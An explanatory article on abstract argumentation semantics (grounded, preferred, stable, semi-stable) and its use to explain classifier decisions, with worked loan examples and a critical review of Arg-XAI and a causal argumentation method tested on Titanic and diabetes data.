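# Explaining classifier decisions with abstract argumentation: grounded, preferred and stable semantics

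## Arguments, attacks and the four acceptance rules

Abstract argumentation is a formal theory developed in artificial intelligence and logic. Given a set of arguments, some of which conflict, it defines which ones a reasoner can accept together. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) presented the theory as an account of how people argue and how a computer might do the same. Researchers have since used it to explain why a classifier reached its decision.

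A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. A lender's classifier, for instance, reads a loan application and returns either "will repay" or "will default". A learning algorithm usually builds the classifier from past examples, and the result can be anything from a short list of rules to a neural network with millions of numerical parameters. The inputs consist of features, meaning recorded properties such as income, debts or age. A feature value pairs one feature with one value or range: sex = female, say, or age under 6.5. A feature-based explanation accounts for a decision by naming feature values that bear on it. (One much-studied kind, the sufficient reason, is a minimal set of feature values that fixes the predicted class.)

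A loan applicant may have both a high income, which is associated with repayment in the lender's past data, and heavy debts, which are associated with default. The classifier still has to return one class. Mentioning only the income in the explanation would hide the debts, but mentioning both wouldn't tell the applicant why one outweighed the other. Classical logic is little help because the rules "applicants with high incomes repay" and "applicants with heavy debts default", taken strictly, contradict each other for this applicant, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction. In a theory of conflict, either rule can be defeated, and which considerations are accepted depends on which ones count against which others.

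### Arguments and attacks as a graph

Dung starts from an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best", and a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first speaker says that negotiation is impossible because the second speaker's government does not recognise the first's (argument p). The second replies that the first speaker's government withholds recognition too (q). Neither has won yet. The first speaker then adds that the second's government is a terrorist government (r), which would justify withholding recognition. If the exchange stops there, the first speaker has had the last word.

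An argumentation framework is a pair (Ar, att), where Ar is a set of arguments and att is a set of ordered pairs of arguments. If (x, y) is in att, x attacks y. For the quarrel, Ar = {p, q, r} and att = {(p, q), (q, p), (r, q)}. One can draw any framework as a directed graph, with a node for each argument and an arrow for each attack. The framework omits the arguments' wording, premises and origin. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, call the theory an "attack (or conflict) calculus" and credit its wide reach to this simplicity. They also warn against treating it as a complete model of argument, since something else has to supply the arguments and attacks.

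The graph uses the same kind of arrow for different sorts of disagreement, including rebutting and undercutting. The "25 years later" retrospective on the 1995 paper *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* gives a medical example. Guidelines prescribe drug D1 for a patient, while a recent trial favours drug D2. The arguments for D1 and D2 rebut each other because their conclusions conflict. A third argument, that the trial rests on too little evidence, undercuts the case for D2 by breaking the link between the trial and the conclusion, without recommending any drug.

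Three definitions carry the rest of the theory. Let S be a set of arguments.

- S is conflict-free if no member of S attacks a member of S. This also rules out any argument that attacks itself.
- S defends an argument x if S attacks every attacker of x. (S attacks y when at least one member of S does.)
- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all of its own members.

In the quarrel example, {p} is admissible because p attacks its only attacker, q. The set {q} is not admissible because r attacks q and q does not attack r.

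The characteristic function F turns defence into something one can compute. It takes a set of arguments and returns everything that the set defends:

F(S) = {x ∈ Ar : S defends x}.

A conflict-free set S is admissible exactly when S ⊆ F(S), where F(S) is the set of arguments that S defends. F is monotonic, so adding arguments to S never removes any from F(S). Dung proves in the Fundamental Lemma that an admissible set stays admissible when one adds an argument it defends. A reasoner can therefore build up a position one defended argument at a time without creating an internal conflict.

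### Four kinds of extension

In abstract argumentation, a semantics is a rule that selects which sets of arguments can be accepted together, called the extensions of the framework. Each of the four semantics below selects from the admissible sets, but they differ in what else they require of a set.

The grounded extension is the most cautious. It is the least fixed point of F, the smallest set S for which F(S) = S. In a finite framework, one can find it by applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set, until a round adds nothing. The first round, F(∅), gives the arguments that nothing attacks, since these need no defence. Each later round adds the arguments that the current set defends. In the quarrel, the first round gives {r} and the second gives {p, r}, because r attacks q, the only attacker of p. The third round adds nothing, so the grounded extension is {p, r} and the first speaker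 wins. Every framework has exactly one grounded extension, though it may be empty.

A preferred extension is an admissible set of arguments that is not part of any larger admissible set. It therefore includes as much as can be defended together, unlike the grounded extension, which includes only what must be accepted. There may be several preferred extensions, each incompatible with the others.

A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. Equivalently, a conflict-free set S is stable if S ∪ S⁺ = Ar, where S⁺ is the set of arguments that S attacks and Ar is the set of all arguments.

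A semi-stable extension relaxes the requirement for a stable extension. The range of a set S is S ∪ S⁺. A semi-stable extension is an admissible set whose range is maximal, meaning that no other admissible set has a range strictly containing that range. Caminada introduced the name in *Semi-Stable Semantics* and credits Bart Verheij with an equivalent idea ten years earlier, called "admissible stage extensions".

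A complete extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends. The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension and the preferred extensions are the largest ones, by set inclusion, so every preferred extension contains the grounded one.

Relative to an extension S, an argument is accepted if it belongs to S, rejected if S attacks it, and undecided otherwise. Baroni and colleagues label these statuses in, out and undec, and for all four semantics the labels and the sets carry the same information. A stable extension leaves no arguments undecided, a semi-stable extension leaves a minimal set undecided, and the grounded extension leaves the largest possible set undecided. Unlike a rejected argument, an undecided one has no accepted attacker, but it has at least one attacker that S does not attack.

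When a framework has several extensions, a further convention is needed to decide whether a single argument is accepted overall. An argument is sceptically accepted if it belongs to every extension, and credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one. If a framework has no stable extension, every argument is trivially sceptically accepted under stable semantics, including arguments that attack each other. Baroni and colleagues avoid this by applying both notions only where at least one extension exists.

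### A loan file with four arguments

Suppose a lender's file on one applicant gives rise to four arguments:

- a: income is high, so the applicant will repay;
- b: debts are high, so the applicant will default;
- c: there is no credit record, so treat the applicant as unknown;
- d: the file can be scored.

Arguments a and b attack each other because they predict opposite outcomes. Both attack c, because a known income or a known debt gives the lender some information about the applicant. c attacks d, because the lender does not score unknown applicants. The attack relation is {(a, b), (b, a), (a, c), (b, c), (c, d)}. Baroni and colleagues use this structure as their example of "floating" acceptance, and Young (2020), in *Notes on Abstract Argumentation Theory*, lists it as "floating reinstatement".

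Seven sets are conflict-free: the empty set, the four sets with one argument, {a, d} and {b, d}. The set {c} is not admissible because a and b attack c, and c attacks neither of them. The set {d} is not admissible because c attacks d, and d does not attack c. The other five sets are admissible: ∅, {a}, {b}, {a, d} and {b, d}.

The grounded extension is empty. Every argument in the file has an attacker, so F(∅) = ∅ and the iteration stops at the first step.

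The set {a} defends a by attacking b, and defends d by attacking c. It therefore grows to {a, d}, which can't grow further because b and c both conflict with a. By the same steps, {b} grows to {b, d}. These are the two preferred extensions. The first attacks b and c, and the second attacks a and c, so both are also stable and semi-stable.

| Semantics | Extensions | Sceptically accepted | Credulously accepted |
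|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | ∅ | none | none |
| Preferred | {a, d}, {b, d} | d | a, b, d |
| Stable | {a, d}, {b, d} | d | a, b, d |
| Semi-stable | {a, d}, {b, d} | d | a, b, d |

In the first row, the rules give different results for d. Whether the applicant is a good risk or a bad one, c is defeated and the file can be scored, so the preferred and stable rules accept d sceptically. The grounded rule leaves d undecided because it accepts an argument only if its defence traces back to an argument that nothing attacks, and this file contains none.

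Both ways of fully settling the dispute include d, so refusing to accept it discards a conclusion they have in common. The argument against accepting d is that the set {d} is not admissible on its own. Defending d against c requires a or b, and the conflict between those two is unresolved. This matters more for explanation than for prediction, because a system that reports d can give two explanations that contradict each other, but none that holds under both ways of settling the dispute.

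A single new fact can change which arguments are accepted. Suppose the lender discovers that the debts belong to someone else with the same name, and adds this as an argument e that attacks b. Nothing attacks e, so the first round of the grounded construction now gives {e}. The second round adds a, whose only attacker was b, and the third adds d, since a attacks c. The grounded extension is {a, d, e}. It leaves nothing undecided, and the preferred, stable and semi-stable rules all return the same set. The explanation of why the file can be scored is now a chain of arguments that ends in a fact about the file.

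### How the four kinds nest, and which of them always exist

Every stable extension is semi-stable, and every semi-stable extension is preferred. The first claim holds because the range of a stable extension is all of Ar, so no range can be larger. For the second, if a semi-stable extension S were not preferred, some larger admissible set T would contain it. T would attack everything S attacks and have at least one member x outside S. S could not attack x, because T is conflict-free. The range of T would therefore strictly contain the range of S, which contradicts the maximality of S's range.

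Caminada also notes that if a framework has at least one stable extension, its stable and semi-stable extensions are the same sets. This is because when the range of one admissible set is all of Ar, no set with a smaller range can be maximal. The semi-stable rule can therefore replace the stable rule without changing the result whenever a stable extension exists.

Neither inclusion runs backwards. Caminada gives a five-argument example that separates preferred from semi-stable. Let v and w attack each other, let w attack x, and let x, y and z attack one another in a ring, x to y to z and back to x. One preferred extension is {v}. It rejects w and leaves the whole ring undecided. The other is {w, y}, which rejects v, x and z and so decides everything. Both are preferred, but only {w, y} is stable and semi-stable. (Zhang and Liu (2026), in *When Stable and Preferred Semantics Agree*, study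 conditions on the graph that prevent such splits.)

A semi-stable extension need not be stable either, since a framework can easily have semi-stable extensions but no stable ones. Zhang and Liu use a framework with two arguments, the first of which attacks both itself and the second. No conflict-free set can contain the first argument, and nothing else attacks it, so no stable extension exists and the only preferred extension is the empty set. A ring of three arguments, each attacking the next, has the same result. Adding one self-attacking argument with no link to a, b, c or d to the original loan file removes both stable extensions, while {a, d} and {b, d} remain preferred and semi-stable. Caminada counts this as a defect of stable semantics, since unrelated material ought not to affect the answer to a question.

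A knowledge base can be free of mistakes and still have no stable extension. Some people in logic programming had concluded otherwise, and Dung argues against them with a matching problem in which any two people may pair up. One man and one woman love each other. Three other people form a love triangle, each preferring the next above everyone else. The triangle has no stable arrangement, so the framework has no stable extension, and its one preferred extension contains only the couple. Likewise, when the stable rule returns no extension for a classifier, someone may have built the graph wrongly, but the evidence itself may also be circular.

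Every argumentation framework has at least one preferred extension, which is a maximal admissible set. People often justify this by noting that the empty set is admissible, but Caminada and Verheij point out in *On the Existence of Semi-Stable Extensions* that this only provides a smallest admissible set, not a maximal one. A finite framework has finitely many admissible sets, so at least one must be maximal. For an infinite framework, the proof needs Zorn's lemma, a principle of set theory, and the fact that the union of an ever-growing sequence of admissible sets is itself admissible.

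That last observation fails for ranges, so an infinite framework can lack semi-stable extensions. Caminada and Verheij describe one with two infinite series of arguments, the As and the Bs, each numbered from 1. Each A attacks itself, and each Bᵢ attacks A₁ to Aᵢ and all earlier Bs. In a third series, each Cᵢ and Bᵢ attack each other, which lets any single B be part of an admissible set. Accepting B₅ rejects the first five As and leaves the rest undecided. Each later B rejects one more A than the B before it, so no choice is best. The example matters little for explaining classifiers, because a graph built from a finite list of feature values, rules or past cases is finite, and every finite framework has at least one semi-stable extension.

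These facts explain why semi-stable semantics appeals to some people who work on explanation. *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026) adopts it for arguments about features because its extensions exist for every finite graph, and because preferred extensions may leave large parts of the graph undecided. In the ring example, the preferred extension {v} leaves three of the five arguments undecided. But every semi-stable extension is also preferred, so the semi-stable rule can exclude an indecisive preferred extension only when a more decisive one exists. On a bare ring of three arguments, it leaves everything undecided, just as the preferred rule does. "Maximal" also refers to containment rather than number, so two semi-stable extensions may settle different parts of the graph, one much larger than the other.

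### Support as a second relation

Dung-style graphs contain only attacks, but much of the evidence in a loan file is favourable. For example, ten years in the same job is a reason to believe that the high income will last. A bipolar framework therefore adds a support relation to the arguments and the attack relation. The meaning of support is less settled than that of attack, and Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex compare three readings in *Bipolarity in argumentation graphs*. Let j, the steady job, support a, the argument that the applicant will repay. On the deductive reading, anyone who accepts j must also accept a. On the necessary reading, anyone who accepts a must also accept j. On the evidential reading, a counts only if a chain of support connects it to basic evidence that needs no support itself. The readings can give different results for the same graph. If a is rejected, j must be rejected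 too on the deductive reading, but it can still be accepted on the necessary reading. Many bipolar systems also derive attacks from support, so that j counts as an indirect attacker of b because it supports a and a attacks b.

### Build arguments, draw attacks, choose a semantics

Explaining a classifier with such a framework takes three steps: building the arguments, identifying the attacks between them, and choosing a semantics. Some writers divide the work slightly differently. In *On the bipolarity in argumentation frameworks*, Amgoud, Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex combine the first two steps and add a step for valuing the arguments before deciding which are acceptable. Baroni and colleagues also combine the first two steps, and add a final step that derives accepted conclusions from accepted arguments.

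The first step is to choose the arguments, which determines what the explanation can include. An argument may be a feature value, a sufficient reason, a past case, a rule or a whole model. In *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity* (2025), three models classify one loan applicant, and two of them predict the same class. Each model is an argument, and models attack each other when their predictions differ. The preferred extensions are {M₁, M₂} and {M₃}, one for each prediction. The grounded extension is empty because every model is attacked.

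The choice of attacks often affects the result more than the choice of semantics. In the original loan file, the designer might decide that heavy debts defeat a high income but not the reverse. This removes the attack from a to b and leaves the other four. Nothing now attacks b, so b and d are accepted and a and c are rejected. All four semantics return {b, d}. The grounded result, which was empty before, now supports the conclusions that the file can be scored and that the applicant will default. No semantics can check whether debts really outweigh income in the classifier's own workings, because a semantics uses only the attacks it is given. That is a question of fidelity, the degree to which an explanation matches what the classifier does.

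In *Argumentation and Machine Learning*, Rago, Čyras and colleagues (2024) reviewed work that combines the two fields, most of it on small tabular datasets. For the third step, they found that the older grounded and preferred extensions were the most popular, along with the sceptical and credulous acceptance that go with them. Many of the systems they reviewed instead use gradual semantics, which give each argument a numerical strength rather than a status.

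## Feature values as arguments, linked by correlation or causal direction

Feature values are the simplest kind of argument about a classifier's decision, because a table of past cases already lists them. The table does not record which values attack each other, for example that being male counts against travelling first class. Arg-XAI, a tool that a group at the University of Perugia first presented in 2022, infers attacks from correlations. Two feature values that tend to occur together support each other, and two that tend to occur apart attack each other. In 2026, three researchers in Texas kept this idea but used causal discovery, a set of statistical methods that infer cause and effect from data, to decide the direction of each attack or support. Both groups tried their methods on records of Titanic passengers, with survival as the class.

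### From a table of records to a bipolar graph

In *Arg-XAI*, Bistarelli, Mancinelli and colleagues (2023) start from a table with one row per passenger. Its columns give ticket class, sex, age, fare, port of embarkation, the number of siblings or spouses aboard, the number of parents or children aboard, and whether the passenger survived.

The tool first turns each column into yes-or-no columns, one for each value. Ages and fares have too many values for this, so the tool looks for cut-offs that separate the classes well, and it measures separation by entropy. If a share p of a group survived, the group's entropy is

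H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Entropy is 0 when everyone in the group survived or everyone died, and 1 when exactly half survived. In the passenger data used in the Maths and Statistics Help Centre's *Decision tree analysis in SPSS*, 139 of 144 first-class women survived, which gives an entropy of about 0.22. Of 50 boys under 13, 27 survived, which gives an entropy of almost 1. The best cut-off leaves the least entropy in the groups it creates.

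Each yes-or-no column is now an argument. Values of the same feature attack each other with weight −1, so no extension can contain both sex = male and sex = female. For every other pair of arguments, the tool computes Pearson's, Spearman's or Kendall's correlation coefficient, whichever the user chooses. A negative coefficient becomes an attack and a positive one becomes a support, with the coefficient as the weight. Correlation has no direction, so at this stage every attack and support runs both ways.

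Bistarelli and colleagues want the arrows to express causality, and they use conditional probability to remove one direction. If P(A | B) is greater than P(B | A), the tool deletes the arrow from B to A. Writing n(A) for the number of records with value A, and n(A, B) for the number with both, the two probabilities are

P(A | B) = n(A, B) / n(B) and P(B | A) = n(A, B) / n(A).

The numerators are equal, so whenever A and B share at least one record, the comparison depends only on which value is more common. The arrow that remains runs from the more common value to the rarer one. In the paper's numerical example, which uses these counts directly, value A occurs in 507 records and B in 117, and the user has set a removal percentage of 30%. Since 30% of 507 is about 152, which exceeds 117, the tool removes the arrow from B to A. If B had been more than 30% as common as A, both arrows would have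 stayed.

Frequency is a poor guide to causes. If a ship had 1,000 passengers, of whom 100 were women and 800 survived, the tool would delete the arrow from "female" to "survived" because 30% of 800 is 240, which exceeds 100. It would keep the arrow from "survived" to "female", even though survival does not determine a passenger's sex. The paper lists other ways of breaking the symmetry as future work.

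### Turning supports into attacks

The tool then has to get rid of the supports, because the authors knew of no software that could compute the probability of an extension directly on a bipolar framework. The conversion has three rules:

- Support closure: if A supports B with weight x and B supports C with weight y, then A supports C with weight xy.
- Supported attack: if A supports B with weight x and B attacks C with weight y, then A attacks C with weight xy.
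- Counter-attack: if A attacks B, and C supports B with weight y, then C attacks A with weight −y.

Once it has applied these, the tool deletes all the supports and keeps the enlarged set of attacks.

Supported attacks are standard and follow from the deductive reading of support, on which anyone who accepts A must also accept B. Yu and van der Torre (2020), in *A Principle-based Approach to Bipolar Argumentation*, show that the choice of reading can change the preferred extensions. In their example, a and b attack each other, c and d attack each other, and a supports c. If a stands for first class, b for third class, c for survived and d for died, ignoring the support gives four preferred extensions, one for each combination of class and fate. The deductive conversion eliminates {first class, died}, while the conversion for necessary support, on which anyone who accepts c must accept a,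 eliminates {third class, survived}.

Arg-XAI's rules give the deductive result here, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a positive correlation. In the Help Centre's data, 118 men and 5 women in first class died, excluding young boys, and no extension of this small graph describes any of them.

The counter-attack rule is less orthodox. Arg-XAI cites *Support in abstract argumentation*, by Boella, Gabbay and colleagues, for its conversion. That paper introduced deductive support, but under deductive support the extra attack runs in the opposite direction. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex illustrate this with exam results. Very good marks in every test support a degree with honours, and one bad mark attacks honours. Anyone who accepts the bad mark must reject honours, and therefore also the claim of very good marks throughout. The bad mark attacks the supporter (a "mediated attack"), whereas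 in Arg-XAI the supporter would attack the bad mark.

When an attack runs both ways, the difference disappears, because the counter-attack is then just a supported attack. When it runs one way, the conversion can decide the outcome alone. Let "male" attack "survived" and let "first class" support "survived", with no other relations:

| Conversion | Attacks | Accepted under all four semantics |
|---|---|---|
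| Arg-XAI | male → survived, first class → male | first class, survived |
| Deductive | male → survived, male → first class | male |
| Necessary | male → survived | male, first class |

None of these graphs contains a cycle, so grounded, preferred, stable and semi-stable semantics all agree on each of them. The accepted set still differs in every row. Under Arg-XAI's rules, support works as a kind of defence, with first class defeating the only attacker of survival. This fits the everyday idea of support, but it also means that an attack no longer has to reflect a negative correlation. The weight of the counter-attack from "first class" to "male" comes from the correlation between first class and survival, regardless of whether most first-class passengers were men. In the Help Centre's data, most first-class adults were men (175, against 144 women).

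### The Titanic run and the meaning of the probabilities

For the Titanic dataset, Bistarelli and colleagues used a correlation threshold of 0.17 and a removal percentage of 30%, the smallest values that kept the graph connected. The bipolar framework had 26 arguments, 131 attacks and 48 supports. Conversion increased the number of attacks to 265, so about half were not in the original graph.

The tool then computes the semi-stable extensions and uses the "constellation" approach to assign each one a probability. It treats the absolute value of an attack's weight as the probability that the attack exists. Each subset of the attacks then gives a possible graph with its own probability, and an extension's score is the total probability of the graphs in which it is admissible. One extension that contains "survived" scored 1, the maximum. Its other members are female, first class, a fare of at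 least 10.4812, embarked at Cherbourg, one sibling or spouse aboard, one parent or child aboard, and age under 0.96.

The score of 1 follows from how the tool builds the graph. The extension contains one value from each of the eight columns. Call any such set S. Every argument outside S is another value of some column, and S contains a value of the same column that attacks it with weight −1, which means with certainty. S therefore attacks everything outside itself. If S has no internal attacks, it is a stable extension, and it stays one in every possible graph, because dropping attacks can't create a conflict and the attacks that S relies on never drop out. Its probability has to be 1, however weak the correlations between its members. (It also follows that the stable and semi-stable rules agree whenever a graph of this kind has such a full profile.)

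The 2022 paper on the tool also reports a run on heart-attack data, where an extension had a probability of 0.737. A probability below 1 means that some of the extension's defence depends on attacks that are missing from some of the possible graphs. It is not the chance that the explanation is right, because the calculation involves neither a patient nor a model.

Even as the probability that the graph contains the attack, the number is hard to interpret, because a correlation measures the strength of an association, not the probability that it exists. With 891 records, a correlation of −0.2 is about six standard errors from zero, so the two values are almost certainly associated. Yet the constellation approach gives a total probability of 0.8 to the graphs that omit the attack.

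Finally, the tool draws a tree with the class at the root. Beneath it are the accepted feature values that support the class, the rejected values that attack it, and the accepted values that defeat them. In the Titanic tree, female defeats male, first class defeats third class, and the higher fare defeats the lower one. Cherbourg supports first class. The written explanation is that the person survived because "she is a woman" with a paid ticket, travelling first class. However, the extension describes a girl under one year old. "Age under 0.96" is missing from the tree because nothing in the tree connects age to survival.

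### Causal discovery in place of frequency

In *Causal Discovery for Explainable AI* (2026), Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio developed another way to find the arrows. A few months later, they combined it with argumentation in *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models*. They bin the features much as Arg-XAI does, but get the arrows from an algorithm called Fast Causal Inference (FCI).

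FCI starts with an edge between every pair of variables. It removes the edge between X and Y if they are independent once the values of some other variables are known. For example, if education affects health only through income, education and health are independent given income, so FCI removes the edge between them. To give the remaining edges a direction, FCI looks for colliders, X → Y ← Z, in which X and Z are independent but become dependent given their common effect Y. Further rules then orient other edges without adding new colliders or cycles. Some edges stay undirected because several causal graphs can produce the same pattern of independence. FCI also allows for hidden common causes, which simpler algorithms of this type assume do not exist.

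The independence test, Fisher's z-test, requires inverting a covariance matrix. The matrix has no inverse if some yes-or-no columns always add up to 1, as "male" and "female" do. Salgado and colleagues therefore run FCI twice at a significance level of 0.01, once without the first value of each categorical feature and once without the last.

The first value of one feature and the last value of another never appear in the same run, so FCI cannot test for a direct link between them. With the sexes in alphabetical order and the ticket classes in numerical order, this rules out testing for a link between male and first class, or between female and third class. Any attack between those values in the finished graph must come from the conversion rules.

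"Majority voting" merges the two graphs. In the January version, an edge stays if either run finds it, but loses its direction if the runs disagree. In the May version, an edge stays if one direction has strictly more votes than the other, and is removed if the runs conflict. With only two runs, one vote is enough if the other run finds nothing, so merging removes contradictions but does not require the runs to confirm each other.

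The outcome is a sink, so arrows may point to it but not away from it, because an outcome is assumed not to cause the values of the predictors. This rules out the arrow from survival to sex in the 1,000-passenger example. The assumption fits medical data less well. Doctors use high blood glucose as one criterion for diagnosing diabetes, so an arrow from glucose to the diagnosis partly reflects how doctors define the disease.

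The method uses FCI to find the edges, then labels each one a support or an attack by the sign of its Pearson correlation. Unlike FCI's tests, this correlation does not hold other variables fixed. If a feature value favours survival within every ticket class but is concentrated in third class, its overall correlation with survival can be negative, and the method will then label the edge an attack when it should be a support.

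From here on, the method resembles Arg-XAI. Values of the same feature attack each other with weight −1, and the outcome becomes two competing arguments, one for each class. The method drops correlations weaker than 0.05, applies the same three conversion rules, and discards derived relations whose weight falls below a further threshold. It treats attacks as probabilistic and computes semi-stable extensions for the 50 most probable graphs. With 57 attacks, there are up to 2⁵⁷ graphs, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. The effect of settings such as the 50-graph limit is part of the question of how stable an explanation is.

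The authors choose semi-stable semantics because semi-stable extensions always exist, because some preferred extensions leave feature values undecided, and because they want an explanation to accept or reject as many feature values as possible. How far these reasons hold depends on the graph, and the extensions shown in the paper don't test them. Each of those extensions has a value for every feature, so each is also stable if the −1 attacks are always present.

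### What the extensions contain

The Titanic data cover 891 passengers. The bipolar framework had 17 arguments, 15 supports and 17 attacks, and the converted one had 18 arguments and 57 attacks. At least 40 of the 57 were absent from the bipolar graph. The authors give two "representative" extensions:

| Feature | Extension with "died" | Extension with "survived" |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | male | female |
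| Ticket class | third | first |
| Fare | under 7.133 | 10.481 to 74.375 |
| Age | under 6.5 | under 6.5 |
| Port | Cherbourg | Cherbourg |
| Parents or children aboard | yes | yes |
| Siblings or spouses aboard | yes | yes |

The second dataset, Pima Indians Diabetes, holds medical measurements for 768 women. Its bipolar framework had 17 arguments, 13 supports and 13 attacks, and conversion produced 18 arguments and 100 attacks. At least 87 of those attacks were new, so the conversion rules contributed far more attacks to the final graph than causal discovery did.

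| Feature | Extension with "diabetes" | Extension with "no diabetes" |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 127.5 or more | under 127.5 |
| Insulin | 121 or more | under 121 |
| Body mass index | 27.85 or more | under 27.85 |
| Age | 28.5 or more | under 28.5 |
| Pregnancies | 6.5 or more | under 6.5 |
| Skin thickness | 31.5 or more | under 31.5 |
| Family-history score | 0.528 or more | under 0.528 |
| Blood pressure | under 69 | under 69 |

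The two diabetes extensions read naturally as profiles of a high-risk and a low-risk patient. Within each profile, the paper links older age and more pregnancies to a higher body mass index, and thicker skin folds to higher insulin. The paper's claim that every value in one extension has a conflicting counterpart in the other is true of only seven of the eight features, because blood pressure under 69 appears in both.

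In the Titanic data, four of the seven features have the same value on both sides. One of them is age, and the extension for death contains "age under 6.5". Taken as an explanation, this would mean that a third-class boy died partly because he was young. The data suggest the opposite. The paper's decision tree also splits at about 6.5 years. In the Help Centre's tree, boys under 13 fall in the "survived" group, though only by 27 to 23, while adult men in first class fall in the "died" group.

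This happens because a member of an extension need not be a reason for the outcome. It only has to be compatible with the other members and defended against its attackers. The two age values attack each other, and a semi-stable extension accepts or rejects as much as it can, so it has to accept one of them unless something else it accepts attacks both. "Under 6.5" can therefore be accepted without contributing to the conclusion. If "6.5 or over" is also compatible with the rest of the set, an otherwise identical extension contains that value instead, and the small child appears only because this extension happened to be printed. Arg-XAI's infant in first class has a similar origin, but there the tree filters out her age.

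The written account of the extension for death mentions sex, class and fare but not age. That choice is sensible, but it is a human interpretation, since semi-stable semantics gives all members of the extension the same status. A simple filter would drop every value that appears in both extensions, because such a value can't explain why one class was returned and not the other. This would leave sex, class and fare for the Titanic, and everything except blood pressure for diabetes.

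The method builds one graph for the whole table, not one for each passenger, and its extensions are typical profiles. The paper nevertheless describes them as local explanations, meaning explanations of individual cases. Neither Titanic profile fits the 175 adult men in first class or the 216 women in third class in the Help Centre's data.

### Two models, one explanation

The method so far does not use a classifier. According to the 2022 Arg-XAI paper, this is an advantage because the explanation depends only on the dataset, not on the learning technique, so the tool works with any model. On the tool's web page, *Arg-Xai*, users first choose a dataset and never specify a model.

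Suppose two lenders train classifiers on the same past loans. One classifier relies mostly on income, the other ignores income and relies on postcode, and they disagree about an applicant. Arg-XAI would build the same graph for both, with the same extensions, because it receives the same table. It could also justify both decisions if the graph has an extension for each class, as the graphs in the 2026 examples do, because the user names the class to explain. The applicant would then learn nothing about the decision from the explanation, since Arg-XAI could have justified the opposite decision too.

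The causal method has the same problem. Its stages are binning, two runs of FCI, merging, conversion and the computation of extensions. Each takes the table or the result of an earlier stage, and none queries a model. The "survived" column records what happened to the passengers, not what a classifier predicted. Trained models appear only afterwards, for comparison. In the January paper, Salgado and colleagues trained a decision tree that was 82% accurate and a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) that was 84% accurate. If both figures refer to the same passengers, the two models must disagree on at least about 2% of them, and the graph can't reflect those disagreements.

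An account of the data can approximate a good model, because a good model learns the patterns in its data, but the approximation works best where the model is right. At 82% to 84% accuracy, a model gets about one passenger in six wrong, and in those cases an explanation of the recorded outcome explains the opposite of what the model returned. People often want explanations because they suspect an error. The May paper opens with a similar worry, that a skin-cancer model may rely on text in the images instead of the skin. A graph built from the data could show that the text correlates with cancer, but it couldn't show whether the model uses the text.

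A related debate concerns SHAP, a widely used method that divides a model's prediction among its features. To score a feature, SHAP estimates how the prediction changes when some feature values are known and others are not, and it can fill in the unknown values in two ways. The observational way preserves the correlations between features, while the interventional way breaks them. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that the interventional way gives credit only to features the model uses. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right choice depends on the application.

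The evidence in that paper includes a loan model. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) reports that the test measured how far applicants could reduce their predicted risk by setting a feature to its average value, and that the interventional scores were the better guide. The 2020 paper concluded that being true to the model suits most uses of explainable AI. The 2021 paper objects that this detaches the model from the population it affects, which makes it harder to judge the model's impact on people.

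That objection is a good reason to study the data, and a graph built from the data might help. If a lender's records tie postcode closely to default, a regulator may want to know that before any model exists. But the objection doesn't show that the graph explains a classifier. Even the observational version of SHAP scores the outputs of a particular model. Replacing the model can change those scores, but by design it doesn't change what Arg-XAI and the causal method produce.

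Replacing the recorded outcomes with the model's predictions before building the graph would solve only part of the problem. Correlations with the outcome would then usually differ between models that disagree, and the arrows into the outcome would describe the classifier's behaviour on these records. But the arrows between sex, class and fare would still describe who travelled on the Titanic. Rago, Baroni and Toni (2022), in *Explaining Causal Models with Argumentation*, avoid this mixture by deriving the argumentation framework from the causal model whose outputs they want to explain.

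### Agreement with SHAP, LIME and decision trees

Both groups checked their explanations against established methods. Bistarelli and colleagues compared their Titanic extension with a decision tree, which predicts "survived" for women in first class whatever their fare, in agreement with the extension. They also used LIME, a method that generates small variations of one record, runs the classifier on them and fits a simple model to the results. For a woman in first class who boarded at Cherbourg, LIME ranked sex and class highest, and both values are in the extension. However, the extension also includes an age under 0.96, so it doesn't describe this woman, who was 24.

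The 2026 work compares lists of important features. SHAP ranked sex, class and age highest for the Titanic, and glucose, body mass index, pregnancies and age highest for diabetes. The paper reports that its extensions retain these features most often. But every feature, even the numbers of relatives aboard, whose effects the paper calls weak, appears in both printed extensions of its dataset, so all the features tie on that count. A count over the 50 graphs might separate them, but the paper does not report one. It also names LIME as a baseline and shows no LIME results.

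The methods all list age, but its role differs between them. SHAP and the decision tree use it to distinguish survivors from victims, while the extensions give it the same value for both.

Some of the agreement on cut-offs also comes from how they are chosen. Binning and decision trees both pick cut-offs that best separate the classifier's classes, and they use the same data. The trees split age at about 6.5 in the Titanic data, and glucose at about 127.5 and age at about 28.5 in the diabetes data, which are the same boundaries that binning chose. Body mass index is an exception, with a boundary at 27.85 in the graph and about 29.95 in the tree.

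The agreement shows that the graphs pick up strong associations, but sex and class predict survival so well that almost any competent method will find them. The agreement can't show that the graphs are faithful to the classifier, because a faithful explanation and a summary of the data would look alike here. One could tell them apart by keeping the data fixed and changing the model, for example by training a classifier without access to sex. Interventional SHAP would then give sex no credit, but the graph would still contain an extension in which being female accompanies survival.

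Salgado and colleagues plan to measure fidelity in future work, and to test whether explanations change as they should when someone changes a feature. They call their results plausible hypotheses about why predictions arise. They are more cautious about causes, because they ran no interventions and had no known causal graph to check against, and both datasets are small, which makes false and missing edges more likely. Hidden causes are also plausible in both datasets. Wealth could affect ticket class and survival on the Titanic, and diet and exercise could affect weight, glucose and diabetes. In the January paper, they add that the choice of bins affects the graph, and that they had not compared their approach with other recent methods for mixed data or measured its stability. Bistarelli and colleagues expect difficulty with larger tables, where features with many values could make the graph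 too big to explain anything.

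## Sufficient reasons as arguments

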